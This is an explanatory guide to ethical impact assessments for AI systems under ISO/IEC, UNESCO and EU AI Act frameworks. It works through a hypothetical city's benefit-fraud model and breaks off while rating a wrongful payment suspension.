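# Ethical impact assessments for AI systems: scope, representative training data and tests for discrimination

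## What an ethical impact assessment is

An ethical impact assessment is a documented process for identifying, rating and addressing the effects of an artificial intelligence (AI) system on people, society and the environment. The organisation that builds, buys or uses the system starts the assessment before committing to the system and revisits it for as long as the system runs. The document records what the system is for, whom it affects, what good and harm it may do them, how serious each effect is and what the organisation intends to do about it. Three international documents are relevant to this process: a 2022 technical report and a 2025 standard, both from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, and a 2023 questionnaire from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

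### Models, providers and the people affected

Most AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical rule that turns information about a case into a prediction or other output. Programmers choose the rule's general form but leave many of its numbers, called parameters, open. A training program then sets those numbers from examples, called training data.

Suppose a city wants to buy a model that picks benefit claims for fraud investigation. The training data are records of past claims. Each record holds features, such as household size, length of claim and postcode, and a label for whether investigators found fraud. The training program computes a score for each record, compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the model's parameters to narrow the gap, repeating this many times. The developers then run the model on test data, which are records they kept out of training, to see how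 well it scores unfamiliar claims. In use, the model scores every new claim, and the city flags those above a chosen threshold and sends them to its investigators.

This procedure cannot distinguish a real sign of fraud from a habit of past investigators. If they spent most of their time on one district, the labels reflect that habit and the model learns it. The fairness findings of an assessment therefore depend largely on checking whether the training data represent the people the system will judge, and whether the model disadvantages people by sex, ethnic origin, age, disability or another attribute on which law or policy forbids discrimination.

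The company that develops or supplies the model is the provider, and the city that uses it is the deployer. The claimants are the affected population, the people about whom the system makes or informs decisions. Caseworkers, not claimants, are the system's users, and a claimant may never learn that a score existed. The people with the most to lose therefore have no say in the purchase, and much of an ethical impact assessment consists of bringing their interests into a decision that others make.

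### Origins and neighbouring assessments

*Putting AI ethics to work*, a review of practical AI ethics tools, traces ethical impact assessment to the technology and environmental assessments of the 1960s and 1970s. The United States pioneered environmental impact statements under its National Environmental Policy Act of 1969–70, and many other countries passed similar laws. Later environmental assessments added forecasts of future consequences and public consultation. Critics objected that these assessments covered physical and economic effects but left out social ones, and social impact assessments followed in the 1990s. They have remained uncommon, largely because social change is hard to define, predict and measure. Ethical assessments of AI systems face the same difficulty. They also mostly lack the legal footing of environmental assessments, whose protocols and consultation duties many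 countries have written into law.

Organisations already run several checks with similar names, and the city's model could need most of them.

An organisation's own risk assessment differs mainly in that it covers harm to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits, wasted money and bad press. The distinction is not sharp. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) puts bias and privacy under risk assessment along with reputational risk, and keeps "impact assessment" for a system's wider effects on things such as equality, human rights and the environment. But the two assessments can rank the same events very differently. The city loses almost nothing when the model wrongly flags a claimant who then loses payments for six weeks and never complains, but a small data leak that reaches the newspapers may do the city a great deal of harm.

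A data protection impact assessment starts from the processing of personal data. According to *Putting AI ethics to work*, privacy impact assessments emerged in the mid-1990s, modelled on environmental impact assessments. Europe later developed them into the data protection version, now a key tool of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The organisation documents what it does with the data, identifies risks and records how it will reduce them. The city would ask whether the model needs postcodes, how long the city keeps the scores and who can see them. The assessment can also cover discrimination, since the GDPR is concerned with people's rights and freedoms in general. It is harder to address whether the city should use a model to look for fraud at all, or how the model affects caseworkers' jobs.

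A fundamental rights impact assessment, which the EU's AI Act requires of some deployers of high-risk systems, checks a system's effects against a list of legal rights. An ethical impact assessment covers those rights as well as effects that no right clearly addresses, such as energy use or the gradual loss of professional judgement among staff. It also weighs benefits. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists human rights assessments and ethical impact assessments as separate tools, though it puts impacts on human rights first among the things an ethical assessment should identify.

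An auditor measures evidence against a fixed criterion, such as a regulation, a standard or an internal target. The auditor needs records to examine and should be independent of the day-to-day management of what is being audited. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) describes algorithmic audits as external scrutiny, usually of a system already in use, though an audit can also form part of an impact assessment. The UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021) placed impact assessment among the open-ended techniques, which require significant judgement about which risks to consider and for which independence is "not strictly required". This lack of required independence is a weakness when a city assesses a product it already wants to buy. But an auditor with a fixed list of criteria may miss a harm that nobody thought to include.

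Timing is a less reliable way to tell these exercises apart. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, distinguishes an impact assessment, which anticipates a system's effects, from an impact evaluation, which examines them once the system is running. An ethical impact assessment that the deployer repeats during use does some of both.

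An ethical impact assessment differs from certification, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. An ethical impact assessment produces findings and a decision, which may be to proceed despite a harm that the organisation has identified but could not remove. A completed assessment therefore does not prove that the system is fair.

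### The three main documents

All three documents are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an organisation's own policy makes them binding. They have different purposes.

The first, ISO/IEC TR 24368, gives an overview of ethical and societal concerns about AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in August 2022 and present it as a foundation for ethical impact assessments (ISO/IEC, 2022). National standards bodies draft ISO/IEC documents in joint committees. This one is a technical report (TR), which ISO explains is a type of document that informs readers and does not specify requirements. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns* (2023).

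The premise is that an AI system can do serious social harm "even if it performs flawlessly from a technical perspective". The report states that it does not advocate any specific set of values, and it leaves the choice of ethical framework to the organisation. It describes three frameworks and a drawback of each. Virtue ethics judges by traits such as honesty, but offers no instructions for building anything. Utilitarianism seeks the most good and the least harm overall, so it permits harm to some for the benefit of the rest. Deontology judges by fixed duties or rules, which are hard to derive and break down when the setting changes. The choice of framework could determine what the city does. A utilitarian might accept wrongly flagging some claimants if the recovered money paid for other people's benefits, while someone who holds to a rule of equal treatment would refuse if the errors fell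 mainly on one ethnic group.

It groups the concerns under fourteen themes:

- accountability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- transparency and explainability
- professional responsibility
- promotion of human values
- privacy
- safety and security
- human control of technology
- community involvement and development
- human-centred design
- respect for the rule of law
- respect for international norms of behaviour
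- environmental sustainability
- labour practices

The grouping follows a survey by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center of 36 sets of AI principles published between 2016 and 2019, and also uses themes from ISO 26000, ISO's guidance on social responsibility. The report acknowledges that principles within one theme can contradict each other.

For working through a particular concern, clause 7.2 offers an ethical review framework of five steps, shown here with the city's model.

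1. *Identify an ethical issue.* The decision-makers go beyond what is legal and efficient to what is good for people and respects them. Issues can surface at any stage, from the first idea to the period after launch. The city notices that a flag may delay payments to people with no savings.
2. *Get the facts.* They gather documents and question the technical staff, and they can also approach people outside the project, such as members of a group that the system is likely to affect or a charity that knows the field. The city asks a claimants' advice service what a delay does to a household.
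3. *List and evaluate alternative actions.* They write down the options and the concerns by which they will judge each one. Among those concerns should be the AI principles that the organisation has adopted. The city compares a purchase as planned, a purchase on condition that payments continue during an investigation, and no purchase.
4. *Make a decision and act on it.* They record the decision, the reasons and any measures to reduce harm, and name who is responsible for carrying them out and for monitoring the results. The record then serves as a precedent for similar cases.
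5. *Act and reflect on the outcome.* Despite its title, this step is nearly all reflection: how the organisation could have noticed the issue earlier, and whether the same remedy would work elsewhere.

These steps would suit almost any ethical decision in almost any organisation. The content specific to AI is in clause 8.2, a long list of questions arranged by theme. Four of them concern fairness and non-discrimination:

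- What has the organisation done to identify and reduce bias in the training dataset?
- Is the data source likely to contain historical bias that the system could perpetuate?
- Are the training data representative of the affected population?
- Do users and other affected people have a clearly communicated way to report exclusion?

The questions are good, but the report provides no tests or pass marks for them. It does not define "representative". It gives no minimum number of records for a group, no limit on how far a group's share of the data may differ from its share of the population, and no method for establishing who belongs to the affected population. A city official could answer yes to the third question based on the provider's brochure alone and still be following the report. For ways of measuring bias, the report refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24027.

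Its definitions distinguish bias from unfairness, which are often confused. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. Fairness is treatment, behaviour or outcomes that respect established facts, social norms and beliefs, free of favouritism and unjust discrimination. According to a note, "bias does not always result in unfairness", and unfairness can have other causes. A fraud model is supposed to treat some claims differently from others, so a difference in treatment is, on its own, little evidence of unfairness. Conversely, a model with equal error rates for every group could still be part of an unfair process, for instance if the city sent its letters of accusation in a language that many claimants cannot read.

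ISO/IEC 22443, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations*, is a planned successor with more practical advice. It reached the formal approval stage as a draft technical specification on 18 May 2026.

ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), explains how to run an assessment. The first half covers the process, from timing, scope and responsibilities through thresholds and impact scales to approval and review. The second half covers what to document: the system and its purpose, the data, the algorithms and models, the place of use, the people concerned, the benefits and harms, and the measures that address them. Annexes provide a taxonomy of harms and benefits, a template, and advice on coordinating the assessment with an organisation's other assessments.

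The ISO/IEC standard calls its subject an AI system impact assessment, not an ethical one. The final draft of January 2025 defined this as a "formal, documented process" by which an organisation that develops, provides or uses AI considers the impacts on individuals, groups and societies. That definition omits the environment, although the published standard's introduction includes environmental harm among the concerns. An organisation can still use this process for an ethical impact assessment if it adds the environment and decides which values to assess against. The draft's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is also useful for systems like the city's. It covers use that the developer or provider did not intend but that follows from readily predictable behaviour, such as a busy caseworker treating a flag as proof of fraud.

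ISO/IEC 42005 is an International Standard, but it contains guidance and no auditable requirements. *ISO 20400 certification* (2023), a notice about ISO's guidance on sustainable procurement, explains that under ISO policy nobody can certify conformity with a guidance standard, because recommendations do not allow the level of scrutiny that certification needs. It warns that offers of such certificates "have no value". The same reasoning applies to 42005, so if a bidder tells the city that its model is "certified to ISO/IEC 42005", the city should ask what the bidder means. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and certification to it is possible. However, such a certificate covers how the company manages its AI work and does not show that any one model is fair.

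UNESCO's document is the closest of the three to a form that an official can fill in. Its origin is the Recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted on 23 November 2021, to apply "on a voluntary basis". Under paragraph 50, states should introduce frameworks for impact assessments, such as ethical impact assessment, that identify the benefits, concerns and risks of AI systems and ways to prevent, reduce and monitor the risks. The assessments should cover human rights, particularly those of marginalised and vulnerable people, as well as labour rights, the environment and ethical and social implications, and should help citizens to take part. In paragraph 49 UNESCO undertook to support interested states with a methodology. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is that methodology. (The tool prints a somewhat different wording as "article 50", so anyone who needs the exact text should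 take it from the Recommendation.)

UNESCO wrote the tool mainly for government officials who buy AI systems, because it sees procurement as one of the main ways algorithms enter sensitive public services. Companies and public bodies that develop their own systems can also use it. The first of its two parts consists of scoping questions about what the project is, whether AI is a proportionate means to its aim, who is responsible and how the people concerned will take part. A team that cannot answer these satisfactorily is not ready for the second part, which covers UNESCO's principles in seven chapters. These deal with safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, oversight by humans, transparency (together with accountability) and people's awareness and understanding of AI. Each chapter has questions about procedural safeguards, followed by space to describe the good and bad effects the system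 may have in its particular setting. The fairness chapter includes the questions on data quality and discriminatory bias.

UNESCO acknowledges that buyers seldom know enough to complete the whole assessment. It suggests that they answer what they can and put the remaining questions to the provider, for example in the questionnaire for bidders. The city could then use the replies to choose between suppliers and write conditions into the contract. The team is meant to begin the assessment at the design stage, use it during procurement and update it at regular intervals after deployment.

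UNESCO also encourages government bodies to publish the completed assessment. It gives the tool two goals, to check a system against the Recommendation and to provide transparency. Paragraph 53 of the Recommendation says that ethical impact assessments should be open to the public "where appropriate". Publication would let the claimants, or an advice service acting for them, dispute what the city and its supplier have written about them. But UNESCO only advises publication, so a city that completes the assessment and doesn't publish it has still used the tool as UNESCO allows.

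## How the scope of an assessment is set

The scope of an assessment is a written statement of the system, uses, people and period that the assessors will examine. Effects outside the scope will not appear in the findings, so the assessors must set the scope before they rate any harm or test any data.

In an invented example, a city that pays benefits to 100,000 people wants to buy a fraud model. The recipients belong to two groups of different ethnic origin, with 70,000 in group A and 30,000 in group B. The fraud team is too small to look at every claim. A caseworker may suspend a claimant's payments during an investigation, typically for six weeks.

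### Describing the system

UNESCO's questionnaire opens with a description of the system, its aim, any wider programme it belongs to and the project's current stage. The aim needs the most care because the later questions about proportionality refer back to it. "Fight fraud" is too vague, since it could mean recovering money, deterring false claims or stopping all overpayments, including those caused by honest mistakes, and each of these might call for a different system. The city writes that the model will choose which claims the fraud team investigates, so that the same number of investigators find more fraud. It adds that the model will not decide whether anyone has committed fraud and will not change anyone's payments.

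The team then fills in a table of features, which draws on a classification framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The team enters who the users are and how competent they are, the sector and business function, and whether the system serves a critical function such as law enforcement or medical care. It also states whether the deployment is a pilot, narrow, broad or widespread. A pilot needs a little more detail, because the district the city picks for it may have a very different mix of claimants from the city as a whole.

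The entry in this table on how much choice users have about the system's output can mislead. The options range from no way to opt out to the ability to challenge, correct or reverse the result. The city's users are caseworkers, who can override a flag, so the city could truthfully give a reassuring answer even though claimants cannot opt out of the score and may not know that it exists. The city should answer the question once for caseworkers and once for claimants.

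The questions on dependencies cover things that the system relies on but the project team does not control. The team states whether the project extends an older one, whether anyone assessed the older one and what has changed since. It also states whether the provider built the model for this purpose or adapted an off-the-shelf one, and lists other models, software packages and data sources with the risk each one brings. UNESCO's example is a pre-trained word embedding, which represents words as numbers based on how people use them in a large body of text. It can reproduce biases in that text, which the project team did not choose.

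Suppose the product offered to the city reads the notes that caseworkers attach to claims. It then depends on how the caseworkers write their notes and on a language component from another company, whose training data the provider may never have seen. The city also lists the earnings records it receives from the tax office. These arrive two months late, so a claimant with irregular work can appear to be hiding income.

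### Proportionality and the uses ruled out

Proportionality screening checks whether the aim justifies the means, given the risks and the alternatives. Under the Recommendation, the chosen AI method should be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim, must not violate or abuse human rights, and should suit the context and rest on rigorous foundations. To apply these conditions, UNESCO asks whether the team considered ways of reaching the goal without an algorithm, whether it considered other AI methods, including computationally simpler ones, and why it preferred the one it chose.

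The city has several alternatives to compare with the model:

- It could choose claims at random. Every claimant would face the same chance of an investigation, and the results would show how common fraud is, though investigators would spend much of their time on honest people.
- It could rewrite its forms and send reminders. This would help if many overpayments come from claimants who forget to report a new job.
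- It could match declared income against tax records and check any claim where the gap exceeds a set amount. A claimant could understand and dispute such a rule.
- It could use a short points list, with a few features and whole-number weights that a caseworker can add up by hand.

UNESCO asks for the team's reasons but sets no standard for them, so a sentence about efficiency would be enough. A stricter city would require evidence. Bidders like to compare their models with random selection, which almost any model should beat. It is more useful to compare them with the points list or the income check, because if a simple rule finds nearly as much fraud, it is hard to justify a model that nobody at the city can explain to a claimant. The city can ask each bidder to run that comparison on the city's own past cases before signing a contract. The results will reflect any flaws in those cases,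 but they are still better evidence than a bidder's marketing material.

The screening also covers the limits that keep the project proportionate. The city decides that the model will score only benefit claims, that no other department will receive the scores and that staff will delete them after a year. For a system already in use, the team also reports how well it has achieved its aim. A precise statement of the aim helps here, because the city can compare how much fraud its investigators found before and after introducing the system.

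The Recommendation rules out using AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. The questions do not define either term. Social scoring usually means rating people on their behaviour across many areas of life and treating them better or worse as a result. Mass surveillance usually means monitoring a whole population, or a large part of it, without grounds to suspect the individuals. UNESCO asks whether the system is intended for either purpose and whether other actors could adapt it to one. If so, it asks what safeguards exist.

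The city's model is not intended for social scoring or mass surveillance, but it could come to be used for both. If the city added parking fines and school attendance to the features, and the housing office used the scores to rank applicants, the result would be close to social scoring. If the city fed in daily bank transactions for all 100,000 claimants, it would be hard to deny that this was mass surveillance. Avoiding these uses depends partly on limits on what data the model uses and how the data and scores are shared, so the city should write those limits into the supplier's contract as well as the assessment.

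Two more questions concern how serious the decisions are. The first is whether an impact could be irreversible or hard to reverse, or could involve life and death. In those cases, the Recommendation requires a human to make the final determination. UNESCO gives prison sentences and medical treatment as examples. Suspending a payment can also do lasting harm, because a family that loses its home during the six weeks does not get it back when the city pays the arrears. The city should therefore answer yes and name the person who decides on each suspension. It should also answer yes to the second question, whether the system could affect fundamental rights, because an accusation of fraud can harm someone's dignity and income.

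### Responsibilities and the people consulted

When a project has a buyer, a provider and several subcontractors, each can easily assume that another is responsible. UNESCO therefore asks who has ultimate authority over decisions about the system, who is responsible for each major workstream and how the people and organisations involved are related. In the city, the head of benefits makes the final decision. The provider is responsible for the model's performance, the fraud team for investigations and the caseworkers' manager for suspensions. If the city names only a "project board", a claimant with a complaint will have trouble finding anyone who can act on it.

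The team then considers its own make-up, including gender, age, ethnic origin, language, disability and economic condition. UNESCO reasons that a team without certain perspectives can miss harms that people outside it would notice. To find the gaps, the members carry out a positionality reflection. They write down their backgrounds and circumstances using a matrix from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They then discuss how these affect their ability to recognise who could be harmed and how. UNESCO prefers that they do this together rather than individually.

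The city's team might discover that none of its members has ever claimed a benefit. That is useful to know, but a member who has always had savings cannot work out from a matrix, or by further reflection, what six weeks without money involves. UNESCO recognises this and expects teams to fill such gaps by consulting affected people.

The scoping questions end with a stakeholder engagement plan. The team identifies the groups the system is most likely to affect, paying attention to people who face several combined disadvantages. It asks who needs the system most and who has the least power to influence it. It then chooses whom to involve and explains why, how, when and with what resources, and how much those people's input will change the project. If the team completes the assessment after deployment, it reports how much of the plan it has carried out.

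The fraud team needs the model most. The least powerful people are probably claimants who do not read the language of the city's letters, have no adviser and depend on the payments for food. An online survey would miss most of them, so the city arranges paid meetings through the claimants' advice service, with interpreters. It also arranges separate meetings with caseworkers and their union, and lists people who never claim but depend on the money, such as children and landlords.

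UNESCO gives two examples of an objective for engagement, making sure the team has identified all adverse impacts and increasing the community's trust in the system. Trust is a poor objective on its own, because a city can pursue it with leaflets and a friendly presentation. The question of how much stakeholder input will influence the outcome is a better check. The city answers that it will not sign the contract until it has replied in writing to each objection from the meetings, and that the conditions for suspending payments are open to change. If nothing were open to change, the city would have to say so, and the claimants could decide whether the meeting was worth attending.

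### Dividing the questions between buyer and supplier

UNESCO lets the buyer decide which questions go to the supplier, because this depends on whether the product is off-the-shelf, who owns the data and how broad the purchase is. It gives two examples as guidance. In one, the buyer does not own the data and does not yet know what the system will look like. In the other, the buyer wants an image recognition system based on its own images and has already consulted stakeholders. The city falls between these examples, since it owns the claim records but has not yet held its meetings. The last column of the table shows a reasonable division of the questions for the city.

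| Part of the assessment | Buyer without data | Buyer with data and an early consultation | The city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and aim | Buyer | Buyer | City |
| Dependencies | Bidders, or later | Bidders, or later | Bidders, plus the city's own data sources |
| Proportionality and ruled-out uses | Buyer | Buyer | City |
| Roles and responsibilities | Buyer, in part | Buyer, in part | City, then the chosen supplier |
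| Stakeholder plan | Bidders, or later | Buyer | City, after its first meetings |
| Data quality and bias | Bidders, or later | Buyer, in part | City for its records, bidders for other data and for test results |
| Privacy | Bidders, or later | Buyer, for the most part | City, for the most part |
| Most other questions | Bidders, or later | Bidders, or later | Bidders, then the city once it has a supplier |

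Both examples rightly leave the buyer to judge proportionality, since bidders have little reason to say that a points list would do. The question about simpler methods is hard for an official without technical training to answer, so the city may need to pay for independent advice. Bidders also have an interest in presenting their own products well, so the city should ask for documents and test results with each answer and make the accuracy of the answers a term of the contract.

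According to UNESCO, the detail of the answers, the extent of engagement and the measures against harm should be proportionate to the project's scale, scope, urgency and expected impacts. Urgency is the doubtful criterion, because a city in a hurry to reduce its losses could use it to justify skipping the meetings with claimants.

### Triage, components and reassessment

ISO/IEC 42005, the standard on impact assessment, covers timing, scope and responsibilities in clauses 5.4 to 5.6. The details below come from its final draft, dated 26 January 2025. ISO/IEC put the draft to a vote from 19 February to 16 April 2025 and moved it to the publication stage the next day, so large changes are unlikely, but the published standard is the source for exact wording.

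An organisation with dozens of AI systems will not want to carry out a full assessment of a system such as a spam filter. Clause 5.4.4 suggests that the organisation consider triage, which means quickly sorting systems by whether they need an assessment. An organisation that reserves full assessments for "high-risk" systems should document what counts as high-risk and what triggers an assessment. The triage can itself be a shorter version of the assessment.

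The draft lets the organisation define "high-risk", and a convenient definition can exempt the systems that most need attention. If the city counted only systems that make decisions automatically, the fraud model would be exempt because it only recommends claims to investigators. A better definition would cover any system that affects who gets money or housing, or who is accused of wrongdoing. The city adopts this definition, so the fraud model goes on to a full assessment.

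Clause 5.5 allows the scope to be the entire AI system or one component that users can use directly, for example after that component changes. The scope can also describe the organisation's role, such as data provider, model provider or service provider. A note warns that changing one component can alter the overall system's impact. If the provider replaces the language component that reads caseworkers' notes, an assessment of that component alone might find better accuracy on ordinary text but miss a sudden rise in flags for claimants whose caseworkers write in abbreviations.

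Where several AI systems connect, the organisation should consider whether to cover them in a single assessment. The draft gives no rule for deciding. One sensible test is whether an output of one system changes what another does to a person. Suppose the city also has a tool that estimates the income of self-employed claimants, and the fraud model uses that estimate as a feature. An error in the estimate can then lead to an investigation, and if the systems were assessed separately, each set of assessors could assume the other was responsible for the problem. The city therefore assesses both systems together. It leaves out its chatbot for opening hours because the chatbot does not affect any score.

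Clause 5.4.2 lists changes after which the organisation should consider a reassessment. For the city, they would include the following:

- *Use and users.* The city starts to use the scores to order home visits, or lets new staff see them.
- *Expectations.* Customers expect something different from the system, such as reasons for each flag.
- *The system itself.* The provider retrains the model on new data, changes its type or complexity, or finds that its performance has changed.
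- *Operating environment.* The city moves claims from paper to an online form, and the information it receives changes.
- *Context.* The law, a contract, an internal policy, the people concerned or the places where the city operates change.

The draft advises organisations to complete the reassessment before they make the change that triggers it. The city can do this for a change it plans, such as a new version of the model, but not for a factory closure that brings in thousands of new claimants who differ from those in the training data. To catch events like this, it decides to reassess whenever the number of new claims in a month rises more than a fifth above the monthly average. It also schedules a yearly review, in case a change is too slow for anyone to notice.

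Under clause 5.6 the organisation assigns responsibility for setting the scope, finding resources, obtaining documents, contacting interested parties and establishing how approval and escalation work. The interested parties can include labour representatives as well as technical, sales and legal staff. The organisation should consider each person's experience, competence and access to information. Access is likely to be the city's weak point, because an assessor can do little without the provider's test results.

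### When EU law requires an assessment

Part of this work will become a legal duty in the European Union. Article 27 of the AI Act, reproduced as amended in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use any high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses a high-risk system to evaluate creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

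The city is a public body, so the remaining question is whether its model is high-risk. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The city might argue that its model only selects claims for investigation, but that argument is weak if a flag regularly leads to a suspension. The city should get legal advice, and it would be unwise to design an assessment that makes sense only if the model falls outside the Act.

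The assessment must contain six things:

1. a description of the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
2. the period and frequency of use;
3. the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect in this particular context;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information that the provider has to supply;
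5. how the deployer will put human oversight into practice, according to the instructions for use;
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. It must update the information if it considers any of these elements to have changed. It must also notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator, of the results, except for some systems that an authority has let onto the market under an exceptional procedure.

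The list is narrower than UNESCO's. Article 27 does not require deployers to consider whether a method without AI would do, or to consult anyone. A recital, which explains the Act but creates no duty, mentions only that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate, particularly in the public sector. A city could therefore comply with Article 27 without speaking to a claimant or considering a points list.

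The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market or in service by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

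According to a recital, this transition depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market. A city that buys a fraud model in 2028 might therefore have until August 2030 to comply, if the provider first sold the same product in 2026 and has not changed its design. Meanwhile, claimants would face the same risks as under a newer product. The GDPR's requirement for a data protection impact assessment applies regardless of these dates.

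The Omnibus also allows a deployer whose data protection assessment already meets part of the Article 27 duty to refer to the relevant sections or copy them in. This saves work on describing the data and the people affected, but it will not help much with the risks if the data protection assessment covers only storage and access, as it often does.

There is no final official template yet. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that carries out the Act, has to produce a questionnaire, and the Commission has invited comments on a draft (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation on the template and accompanying guidance. Deployers need the help, since many of the providers, deployers and experts interviewed by the EU's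 rights agency did not know how to assess or reduce the risks systematically, according to the EUAA's *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025).

Until the template is final, the city can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide has five phases and is written particularly for public authorities. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) discusses how to combine a fundamental rights assessment with an ethical one, but it is written for EU-funded researchers and is not official guidance.

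### Two boundaries for the same model

The city still has to decide what counts as part of the system. It could assess only the model, from its input features to the flags it produces, or it could also include the caseworkers who respond to the flags and the investigations that follow. Both choices are defensible, and they can lead to different findings.

With the narrow boundary, the provider can test the model before the sale, and the city can put every bidder's model through the same test. If the test shows a difference between groups A and B, everyone knows that the model produced it and who has to fix it.

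Suppose the model flags the same share of claimants in each group and makes the same kinds of error equally often, so the narrow assessment finds no disadvantage. The city then uses its files from past years to examine what happens after an investigation begins. Caseworkers suspended payments in 20% of investigations in group A and 40% in group B. The difference comes from a rule that applies to everyone, under which caseworkers suspend payments if a claimant has not sent the requested documents within ten days. The letters requesting them are in one language, and many people in group B need help to read them.

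If that practice continues, a claimant in group B will be twice as likely as one in group A to lose payments after the city introduces the model, even though the model treats the groups alike. No test of the model could have found this, because the difference arises after the model has produced its score. The city would need the provider to fix a problem in the model, but it could address this one itself, without new software, by translating its letters, extending the deadline or continuing payments until the investigator has found something.

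A wider boundary can also make a finding less serious. A model might wrongly flag people in group B more often, while a caseworker clears most wrong flags by phone the same day and no payment stops. The narrow assessment would report a serious disparity, and the wide one would report a smaller harm that depends on caseworkers still making those calls. The city would still be wrong to ignore the model's errors, because the calls are the first task the office drops when it is short of staff.

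Legal reasoning mostly favours the wider boundary. Article 27 starts from the deployer's processes, and the European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus that harmful bias can also result from what deployers do. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, go further and argue that even a provider has to assess legal risk through deployment scenarios. They propose a what-if analysis that begins with a general setting, such as law enforcement, and then checks specific uses, such as facial recognition or predictive policing, for breaches of legal duties and harm to rights. A provider of fraud models would then have to consider both a buyer that suspends payments whenever the model flags a case and one that never does. The argument is conceptual and the method is untested, but it explains well why the city cannot rely solely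 on a provider's statement that its model is fair.

An assessment with the wider boundary takes longer and needs records that the provider does not have. Past files are an imperfect guide, because caseworkers may behave differently once a computer has marked a claim as suspicious. The wider boundary also needs a limit, or the assessment will never finish, since an investigation can lead to an appeal, a debt, an eviction or a child's change of school.

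The city uses both boundaries, the narrow one to compare bidders and the wider one to decide whether to go ahead, because claimants experience the whole process, not only the score. The wider scope runs from the data that enter the model to the end of any appeal. It includes the use of investigation results to train the next version, since a skewed choice of whom to investigate could otherwise feed back into the model unnoticed. It leaves out people who are entitled to benefits but stop claiming for fear of an investigation. They do not appear in the claim records, so the city cannot count them from its own data. The city records the omission and the reason for it, and asks the advice service to report any such people it meets.

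## How impacts are rated

After its meetings with claimants and caseworkers, the city has a long list of possible harms, from duller work for caseworkers to a family losing its home, and cannot give them all the same attention. Rating the harms sets priorities among them. Under some methods, the rating also determines what the organisation must do before using the system.

### Severity and likelihood

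UNESCO provides one table for good effects and one for bad effects in each of the seven chapters on its principles. The team rates every harm separately for severity and likelihood. Severity is measured by scale, scope and remediability, which come from Principle 14 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 document on companies' responsibilities to the people their business affects. UNESCO also applies these three measures to the environment, other living things and diffuse effects, such as a change in how the public sees a group that already faces discrimination.

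*Scale* means how grave the harm is. It has four levels:

- *Catastrophic* harm includes death, irreversible physical or psychological injury, loss of liberty and the loss of a whole community's welfare.
- *Critical* harm does significant and lasting damage to people's dignity, autonomy or physical or psychological integrity, or to democratic society.
- *Serious* harm does temporary damage of the same kinds.
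- *Moderate or minor* harm does none of this damage, even temporarily.

*Scope* means who suffers the harm and for how long. The team lists primary parties, who use the system or to whom it is directly applied, and secondary parties, such as their families. It also brainstorms unlikely scenarios to list people whom the system might affect unexpectedly. The timescale can be short-term, medium-term, long-term or intergenerational, but UNESCO does not define these periods in months or years.

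*Remediability* is how easily people can return to the situation they were in before the harm. It is high for an annoyance, such as time spent correcting a record, and medium for stress or extra costs. It is low for economic loss or worsening health that people overcome only with serious difficulty, and very low for death or long-term illness.

*Likelihood* runs from low to very high. The descriptions mostly restate the labels ("high" means the harm is probable), but the team should consider the incentives of developers and users, national law and how well users understand AI.

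These criteria overlap. Critical harm differs from serious harm mainly in whether the damage lasts, which the timescale and remediability ratings also cover. If a team turned the levels into numbers and added them up, it could count the same fact three times. UNESCO asks for a written justification of each rating but provides no formula for combining the ratings. For setting priorities, it cites Principle 24 of the UN document, under which an organisation deals first with the harms that are most severe or that would become impossible to remedy if it delayed.

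In the last column of the table for bad effects, the team explains how far its existing safeguards reduce the harm and what else it will do to prevent or redress it. It also describes the extreme cases in which it would stop the system immediately, and the cases that call for an investigation and redress within a time limit that it has to justify. In the safety chapter, it also explains how it will keep the harm from happening again.

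The question about stopping the system is especially useful before launch, because officials who have defended a system for two years will find it hard to say what would count as failure. But UNESCO sets no minimum, so a team could write a condition that will never be met. The conditions should describe events that someone will notice, and the team should name the person who can switch the system off.

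### Rating a wrongful suspension

An honest claimant flagged by the model could miss the ten-day deadline for documents and lose payments for six weeks. UNESCO asks teams to specify where a harm affects some groups more than others, so the city rates this harm twice.

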